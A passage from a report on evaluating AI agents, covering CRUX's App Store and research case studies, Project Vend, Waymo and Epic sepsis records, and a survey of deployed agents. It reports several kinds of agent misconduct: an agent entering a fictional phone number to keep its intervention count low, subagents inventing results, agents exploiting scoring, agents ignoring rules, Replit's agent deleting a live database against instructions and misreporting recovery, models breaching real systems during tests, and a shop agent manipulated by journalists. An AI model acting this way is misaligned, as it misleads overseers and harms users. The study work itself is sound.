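In the real run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking for Apple's decision, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every 5 minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent began delegating the checks to subagents (helper agents with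 a narrower job) and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

People intervened five times:

- Two interventions involved Apple's security dialogs, such as two-factor authentication, which block simulated clicks.
- One was the human approval that Apple's policy requires before release.
- One was a restart after OpenClaw crashed.
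- One was the agent's own fault. It could not find login details that the researchers had already given it.

After a team member suggested reusing the earlier credentials, the agent found a stored access key and resumed checking for Apple's decision. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the lapse to poor memory over a long task, since the agent could use the credentials once it found them.

The logs also show a mistake that is not included in the count of interventions. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for fictional use instead of asking the researchers for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway. It also approved an app whose sound switch does nothing and whose store page has a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Publication is therefore a weak test of quality. It was also a fairly easy test for the agent, because Apple's reviewers raised no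 substantive objections that it had to answer.

### A shop, a village and a compiler

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier case studies. One of them, Project Vend, began in June 2025, when Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. The agent managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost a lot of money through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts.

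The second phase used newer models and added more locations, and the agent made a profit each week. But journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated it into giving its goods away. The agent had become better at ordinary trading but was still vulnerable to people who wanted it to fail. Similarly, updates that repaired drift in malware detectors did little against evasion. The two phases differed in several ways, so the results don't show which change made the shop profitable. Kapoor and colleagues report that for the third phase, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave a Claude-based agent the job of running it at a profit, including hiring the staff.

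AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat. Their goals have included raising money for charity, organising events and finding subscribers for a newsletter. In the logs, agents made things up, misjudged how well they were doing and repeated actions that achieved nothing. They also failed to finish basic tasks because they had trouble using ordinary on-screen interfaces. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better and could keep a project going for several weeks.

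Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work in parallel for two weeks to write a C compiler. It could compile the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the code reached about 100,000 lines, the agents' bug fixes also began to break things that had worked before.

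Readers disagreed sharply about this result. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed out that a competent engineer would have written a better compiler. The first problem users reported on the project's page was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners. The experiment was good evidence that agents can work productively for weeks on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for use.

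These cases fit the argument that agents do best where success is easy to check. The compiler agents could run standard tests at any time. In another case, an engineer at Cloudflare used an agent to rebuild a popular web framework in about a week for $1,100, with the original's test suite as a guide. The shopkeeper agent had no comparable way to check whether a discount was wise. But the pattern is suggestive at best, because people chose these tasks for many different reasons and often the only account of a case comes from those who ran it.

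### Six days on an unpublished research question

In CRUX's second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents a task with no automatic check (the numbering follows MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an agent work on each question without seeing the paper. Some of each paper's authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

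The method avoids contamination because the answers were not yet public. It also avoids relying on ordinary peer review, which can be close to random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer who submits enough AI-written papers could therefore get one accepted by luck and report only that one.

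One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tabular data. Each agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw) had $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate compute budget for experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and they thought that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

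According to the logs, the trouble began when the agents' first ideas failed. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried and abandoned six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments with artificial data. It then concluded that no method of the kind it wanted could work, and spent its remaining time writing a paper reporting this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

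The agents could have another AI model review their drafts, and none of these internal reviews recommended acceptance. The last review of the second paper made the same criticism as Nguyen, that six failed attempts do not establish that nothing works. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. It is unclear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

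The agents also managed time and money poorly. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they had instructions to use it and could check the balance at any time. They also acknowledged rules early in the run and later ignored them. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift and think it happens because an agent on a long project has to keep compressing its record of earlier work. The mislaid credentials in the App Store experiment look like a similar problem. A benchmark of one-hour tasks would probably not reveal either failure.

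The researchers found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a finding look better, although seven of the 11 collaborators had expected it to cherry-pick its results. They did find five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught all five.

### How far to trust the rejections

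The graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. They surveyed collaborators with a range of views before the runs, and published the reviews and most of the underlying material so that others can check their interpretation.

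The time limit is a more serious problem. The original authors spent months on their papers, and nobody tested human researchers on the same question with a six-day limit. The study's researchers reply that the agents did not use all the resources they had, and that the main criticisms concerned the agents' judgement, not the number of experiments. This is a good reply for the two main runs.

In a third run, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the second question in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money by the time it began to scale up a promising method. The budget therefore partly explains why its experiments were too small, but the agent chose how to spend it. The run also reproduced many of the other failures with a different model and scaffold, so OpenClaw alone is unlikely to have caused them.

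The task itself may have encouraged one failure, the second agent's negative result, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Even so, a person with five days left could have started again.

### When the agent knows that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues cite work from Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research that found it in several generations of models, which sometimes behaved differently as a result. Telling an agent about a test may change its behaviour, and concealing the test may not prevent this, because the agent may work out that it is being tested.

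CRUX told the agent that it was being evaluated. Hiding this is getting harder as models improve, and the group publishes its studies online, where a future agent could read about them during a task. Telling the agent also let the researchers explain that it would be judged on how often it needed avoidable help, but could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Without that explanation, the agent might have avoided asking for help and failed unnecessarily.

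They also argue that evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for tests of conduct, where a model might behave well only because it knows it is being tested. An agent that succeeds in a test of capability can do the task, whether or not it knew about the test.

This is convincing for successes, because an agent can't get Apple to approve an app merely by knowing that researchers are watching. It is less convincing for failures, because an agent that fails may have held back or misunderstood what the testers wanted.

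Capability and conduct are also hard to separate in CRUX's own experiment. It measured how independently the agent could work by counting avoidable interventions, and the agent had been told it would be judged on this count. The agent invented a phone number, which kept the count at one, when asking for a real number would have raised it to two. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that announcing the test may have encouraged the invention, and a single run can't show whether the agent would otherwise have asked. This weakens the evidence that the agent needs only one avoidable intervention, but not the evidence that it can publish an app.

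The airline cares mostly about the agent's conduct. If the refund agent checks every letter carefully because it recognises a test, its laboratory score will be too high. The developer could run the same tasks with and without telling the agent that it is being tested, then compare the results. A difference would suggest that the agent behaves differently when it knows about the test, but finding no difference wouldn't rule this out, because the agent might have recognised the test both times.

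### Harm to people outside the test

A test on live systems can affect people who never agreed to take part. For example, agents in AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A test that is meant to be sealed off can also do harm if it is set up wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Testers who rely on a sandbox therefore need to check that it is closed, both before and during the run.

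The App Store experiment had several safeguards. The dry runs stayed out of Apple's review queue, the agent worked on an isolated virtual machine, and a person had to approve the public release. The researchers also told Apple's security team about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use the same method. A spammer would need to do the eight hours of preparation only once, however many apps followed.

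These precautions did not stop the false phone number from reaching Apple. The researchers checked the agent's progress once a day and discovered the number only in a later review of the logs, which could explain the action but not undo it.

### What a few runs can establish

At the 95% confidence level, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and two failures in two independent runs are compatible with a rate as high as 78%. The counts from the App Store and research studies are therefore very weak evidence about reliability. The logs provide more evidence, showing that the research agents' papers were not close to succeeding and that similar failures appeared in all five runs, including two earlier pilots. But the five runs covered only two questions, and the same team interpreted all the logs.

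Case studies are also a poor way to rank agents. Suppose agent A succeeds at a task 60% of the time and agent B 40%. If each gets one run, there is a 48% chance that both succeed or both fail, and a 16% chance that only B succeeds, which would rank the worse agent first.

When a person helps an agent, it is hard to tell what the agent achieved on its own. In one case that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when working alone and produced solutions that exploited the scoring. One of them succeeded with a person guiding it, so crediting the agent alone for that success would be misleading.

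The group says case studies are meant to find the upper bound of what agents can do. A success shows only that the bound is at least that high, and a failure doesn't establish a limit, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the result. Results from repeating the study a year later would not be directly comparable, since the agent could by then find other people's solutions online.

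### Six recommendations for reporting

Almost every case study in the group's survey lacked at least one thing that outsiders would need to interpret it, such as a record of human help or public logs. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations:

- *Define what the study measures.* The researchers should state which ability they are testing and what would follow from a success. Much of the argument over the C compiler came from leaving this open.
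- *Document human help.* People may help with incidental obstacles, but the report should record when, why and how. Readers can then disagree about what was incidental. CRUX blamed the crash on OpenClaw rather than the agent, for instance, and describes this as a judgement call.
- *Analyse the logs and release them.* Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so no single team will find everything in them. For the research study, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent more than a hundred hours on this work. Other researchers can then use the data, as *Transect* (2026), a paper on how to keep track of what agents do in long evaluations, did for a case study.
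- *Monitor the agent while it works.* A second agent could watch the first and flag anything unusual, such as a batch of emails to strangers, before it does much harm.
- *Do dry runs.* These expose faults in the scaffold and unstated assumptions about the task before they can spoil the main result.
- *Report the cost.* Agents often do better with more money, so readers need to know how much a success required. Where possible, researchers should also report the success rate for a given budget. A breakdown is useful too. The App Store total of $1,000 makes automated submissions look expensive, but a spammer who checked for Apple's decision less often would pay little more than the $25 that it cost to build and submit the app.

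## Records, incident reports and surveys of deployed systems

A case study follows one agent closely for a few days, but hospitals, regulators and companies hold evidence about systems that have handled thousands of real cases over months or years. Researchers did not choose these tasks. The main weakness of this evidence is selection bias, meaning that the cases it includes differ from those it leaves out. Operating records omit events that nobody logged, incident reports mostly omit successful runs, and surveys of current users miss people who have stopped using the system.

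### A sepsis model and the hospitals that use it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model is a classifier, not an agent, but outside researchers have tested it repeatedly, so readers can compare the developer's figures with the model's performance in use.

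Epic's internal documentation reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, calculated an AUC of 0.63 from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. About 70 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged about 23 of those, along with nearly 160 stays without sepsis.

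Epic's figures were probably too high for this use from the start, so the difference may not reflect decay since Epic's tests. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could be credited with predicting cases that doctors had already suspected.

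Hospitals also differ in their patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a single figure from the developer could be about right for one hospital and badly wrong for another.

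Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each one switched over:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
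|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of the tested sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures held up. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. So a large gap between a developer's score and a hospital's can be avoided, at least when the developer fixes known faults and each hospital tunes the model.

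At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This left 70% of Michigan's cases (last row of the table). The model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all cases there.

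The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so they missed every case that nobody treated. The model could also affect the hospital records used to evaluate it, since an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

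The choice of hospitals also introduces bias. All four tuned the model and had researchers to check it, while many hospitals install such tools without testing them locally. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report crashes, including minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

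| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

An update from Waymo in September 2026 covers 270 million miles and gives almost the same percentages.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but the crash reports are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. The most debatable step is an adjustment for the 32% of human injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.7, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The human rate covers all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. Waymo adjusted for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and the cities get little snow.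 These limits alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because deaths are rare.

The average reduction hides large differences between crash types and cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles. Most of that gap comes from the human drivers, whose injury rate was three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were 0.70 in San Francisco and 0.91 in Los Angeles.

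### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with this release, so a test of the old software would not have revealed it.

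Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had a fix by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It believed the fixed cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

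*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the fix. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Any of those nine that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA said in its filing that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

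The incidents after the fix show that it didn't eliminate the problem. Although they are the majority, the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the fix is much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it (invented figures), 60% would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to three. A proper comparison would also need the number of times that cars met a stopped bus in each period.

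### How both records can be true

The school-bus record is consistent with the crash record because driving past a stopped bus is dangerous but rarely causes a crash. None of the incidents covered by the recall ended in one, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Even if ten of them had injured someone, the rate would have risen only from 0.71 to about 0.76 per million miles, still 81% below the human rate. A crash rate therefore can't be used to detect a failure that is rare and usually harmless, even if it could occasionally cause serious harm.

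Waymo may also be right that its cars are better than human drivers around school buses. Its safety chief told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a comparison would require knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. Waymo's statement gives only "thousands" of encounters a week nationwide.

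Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars run the same software, so a weakness in one is usually a weakness in all of them. If one car misjudges a school bus, others are likely to make the same mistake in similar situations. But one update can also fix the whole fleet in under two weeks.

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at the same time that some replies came late, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day.

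The cars could handle a single dead traffic light, but thousands at once were harder because the system depended on how quickly people could answer the cars' requests. A laboratory test that presented dead lights one at a time would have missed this. The airline could have the same problem in a storm if its booking system fails and the refund agent passes every request to staff within the same hour.

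### When the supplier changes the model

Waymo builds and operates its own cars, so it could trace the school-bus fault to a particular release. A company that uses another company's language model may not know that the model has changed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. These figures show a change in behaviour, but not necessarily a loss of ability. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running unedited, but a user could easily delete them.

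The first version of the paper had reported a much larger drop on prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in that test was prime. Critics pointed out that the March model had nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always "not prime", so neither score measured mathematical ability. However, even a formatting change is a failure for a company whose software runs the model's code automatically.

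Since then, developers have published their own accounts of periods when their products got worse. These describe three different kinds of change:

- *Changed weights.* Weights are a model's parameters. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery.
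- *Changed settings.* In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent, to shorten waiting times. Users complained that the agent had got worse, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. The weights had stayed the same.
- *Infrastructure faults.* In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's models. One of them sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.

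Each kind of change needs a different precaution. Suppliers often let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which protects them from new weights but not from server faults or new defaults in the supplier's scaffold. The airline can set the amount of reasoning explicitly instead of relying on the default. It has to keep checking the agent's work to catch server faults.

Small faults are hard to detect in this way. If a server fault ruined 0.8% of the airline's requests, the success rate would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2 points on a sample of 1,000 requests. In the Anthropic case, a user whose request had gone to the wrong servers was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some users got a string of bad answers while most noticed nothing. Comparing success rates between accounts or servers might reveal this pattern,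 which an average over all users would hide.

Post-mortems are also a biased sample. A developer writes one when enough people have complained and its engineers have found the cause. Unnoticed declines and mistaken complaints don't lead to post-mortems. The published accounts show that all three kinds of change happen, but not which is most common.

### What an incident can establish

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it online. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

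One such case refutes the assumption that a written instruction will always stop an agent. It also justifies Replit's repair, because an agent that can't reach a live database can't delete it, however often the agent fails. But we can't tell from it how often Replit's agent deleted data, or whether other companies' agents were any safer.

The number of published incidents depends on three things. If N is the number of runs, p the probability that a run fails in a certain way and r the probability that somebody reports such a failure, then

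expected number of reports = N · p · r

Suppose that agents perform 20 million runs in a year and that 20 reports of deleted data appear. The failure rate could be one in a million if every failure was reported, or one in 10,000 if only 1% were, and we can't tell from the reports which is right. If there are 40 reports the next year, the agents may have become less reliable, but people may also have used them more or reported failures more often.

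The probability that an incident is reported can vary a lot between places and over time. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district can document violations that a bus driver might miss. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses because of media reports, according to the opening form, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Such publicity probably leads people to look for and report more cases.

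A good investigation can still explain how a failure happened. In one of the best-documented cases of 2026, a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin on 12 January, after Waymo had fixed its software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

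An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, but no crash occurred.

The cause was different from the one in the recall, although the two failures would have looked much the same from the bus. The August software could make a car drive on because the car seemed to be in the way. In January, the car stopped and asked for help, but the person meant to prevent a mistake gave the wrong answer. Tests of the driving software alone would not have found this problem. The airline should likewise test what happens after its agent passes a case to staff, because the customer's result depends on both the agent and the staff.

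Five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the bus during that stop. Most incident reports lack even this rough comparison with what people did in the same situation, which makes it hard to judge whether an agent did worse than a person would have.

The same question arose later that month, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo is under investigation, so its estimate needs an independent check. If it is right, the incident is partly evidence in the car's favour, because the car hit the child at a lower speed than an attentive human driver would have.

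### A survey of agents in use

Because companies rarely publish records of their agents, researchers have asked developers directly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems that were in production or in a pilot phase. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies:

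| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model checks the agent's output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| No benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, even if the 31 respondents were a random sample. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figure is the share who use human evaluation at all. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share who depend primarily on human evaluation.

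The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users. An A/B test can show that a new version is better than the old one, but not that either is good enough. The other five teams built their own benchmarks, which they could not easily reuse elsewhere. Some teams learn about mistakes late. One agent helps clinics get approval from insurers, and its developers find out about errors only through financial losses or delays for patients.

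Interviewed teams also reported that their instructions, scaffolds and tests had come to depend on the behaviour of a particular model, so upgrading to a newer one could break a working system. One team had to keep old models running alongside the new ones. Of the 20 teams, 14 did no fine-tuning, partly because they would have to repeat it whenever the model changed. An existing agent may therefore not improve when it switches to a new model with a higher benchmark score.

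### Limits that hide a decline

The teams in the study managed to deploy their agents largely by restricting them. Of the 20 teams, 16 had the agent follow a planned sequence of tasks. Some agents could read data but not change it, and others worked in a sandbox until their output had passed checks. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's employees, who can spot mistakes more easily than customers can.

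These precautions are sensible, but they make the agents' records a poor guide to how the agents would perform without them. In the earlier example, a website change lowers an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 97%. Its success rate then falls from 95% to 86% on five-step tasks, and would fall from 61% to 22% on 50-step tasks. But an agent that has to stop after ten steps never attempts a 50-step task, so its record would show only the smaller decline.

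Human checks can hide a decline completely. If an airline's staff correct every wrong refund before paying it, customers will get the right amount whether the agent is right 95% or 75% of the time. The decline would appear only in how often staff change the agent's decisions and how long they spend on each case, so the airline should record both. Staff may also start to approve decisions without reading them, and the resulting drop in corrections would look like an improvement in the agent.

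Passing difficult cases to people has a similar effect. In two of the interviewed teams, a second model rated its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts reviewed the low-rated ones. If the agent gets worse but the ratings remain reliable, more cases go to experts while accuracy on the remaining cases stays high. Both teams also had experts check a random sample of the high-rated answers, which can reveal mistakes the ratings missed.

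Restrictions that keep an agent out of difficult conditions also keep it from failing under them, but the agent still needs testing under those conditions because the restrictions may be loosened. After a year of good results, a company may well allow 50 steps instead of ten, or stop reviewing refunds under $100. Those results came from an agent that took at most ten steps and had its refunds reviewed, so they don't show how well it will work without those limits.

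The survey also leaves out systems that companies have abandoned. Suppose 100 companies each launch an agent, and 60 of the agents succeed on 85% of tasks while the other 40 succeed on 60%. If the companies with the weaker agents shut them down, a survey a year later would find an average success rate of 85%, although the average at launch was 75%. The restrictions that surviving systems share also may not be the reason they survived. If the abandoned agents also stopped after ten steps, the step limit doesn't explain why the others survived, but a survey of surviving systems can't show whether the abandoned ones had that limit.

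Pan and colleagues acknowledge several other biases. Companies decided whether their teams could take part, survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers present their results as evidence of how developers work, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A follow-up could ask the same teams a year later which of their agents were still running, and include the ones that had been shut down.

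## How to design a study that tests generalisation

Records from a restricted agent can't show how it would perform with fewer restrictions. An airline that wants its refund agent to pay customers without review therefore needs a study designed for that decision. The example below follows such a study from the first claim to monitoring after launch. As before, all the airline's figures are invented.

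### State the claim

No test could refute the claim that the agent "handles refunds well". Le advises researchers to match the design to the decision, state which population the result covers, and report the conditions under which it would not hold. The airline has to decide whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $200 on its own, so it writes down a claim with four parts:

- *Users.* Customers who write in English by email or web form, but not travel agencies.
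- *System.* One fixed version of the model, its instructions and its tools, connected to the current booking system.
- *Period.* The six months after launch.
- *Acceptable failure.* The agent handles at least 85% of requests correctly, passes no more than 20% to staff, and never pays the wrong person during the study.

The agent scored 90% in the laboratory, and the airline will accept a fall of up to 5 points, to 85%. It sets a separate limit on payments to the wrong person because a good average could hide them. It also limits handovers, because an agent could avoid mistakes by passing every request to staff.

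*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding whether an agent is fit for a particular job. The paper comes mainly from Scale AI, which sells evaluation services. The researchers tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records and assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases an agent passed to them. One agent met the 76% target only by passing every case to a person.

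Two other agents were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when working alone, but needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% respectively to meet the target. At 10,000 requests a month, that would be a difference of 960 reviews. The researchers attribute the gap to the agents' confidence ratings, since the agent that needed less review was better at giving its wrong answers low confidence. The airline should therefore measure the agent and its reviewers together, because accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much work will remain for staff.

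The airline also has to define "correct" before the test. Here it means the right amount, paid to the right person, with no other change to the booking.

### Pair each assumption with a test

The claim depends on beliefs about customers, tools and staff. For each belief, the airline chooses a test and decides in advance which result would refute it:

| Assumption | Test | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|
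| The agent can cope with how customers write | Run it on 200 real first emails | Success is more than 5 points lower than on tidy versions of the same emails |
| It notices when a tool fails | Return an empty list for 50 bookings that exist | It tells more than two customers that they have no booking |
| It follows a new fare rule | Change one rule in a copy of the system | It applies the old rule to more than 5% of affected requests |
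| It treats similar customers alike | Change only the customer's name in 200 requests | More decisions change than when it runs the same requests twice |
| Staff catch its mistakes | Add 50 known errors to its proposals | Staff approve more than five |

Some of these tests can reuse the paraphrases, injected faults and changed tool formats from Rabanser and colleagues. The airline should use harsher faults, since most of theirs disappeared after automatic retries. The last test checks whether reviewers catch the agent's mistakes, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed but did not check. If reviewers approve most of those mistakes, sending them more cases achieves little.

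### Equal scores can hide different agents

Suppose the developer has written three versions of the agent's instructions, and each scores 90% in the laboratory. The versions could still behave very differently once conditions change, so it may not be safe to pick just any of them.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Developers can't distinguish these models by testing on that data, so arbitrary choices determine which one they get.

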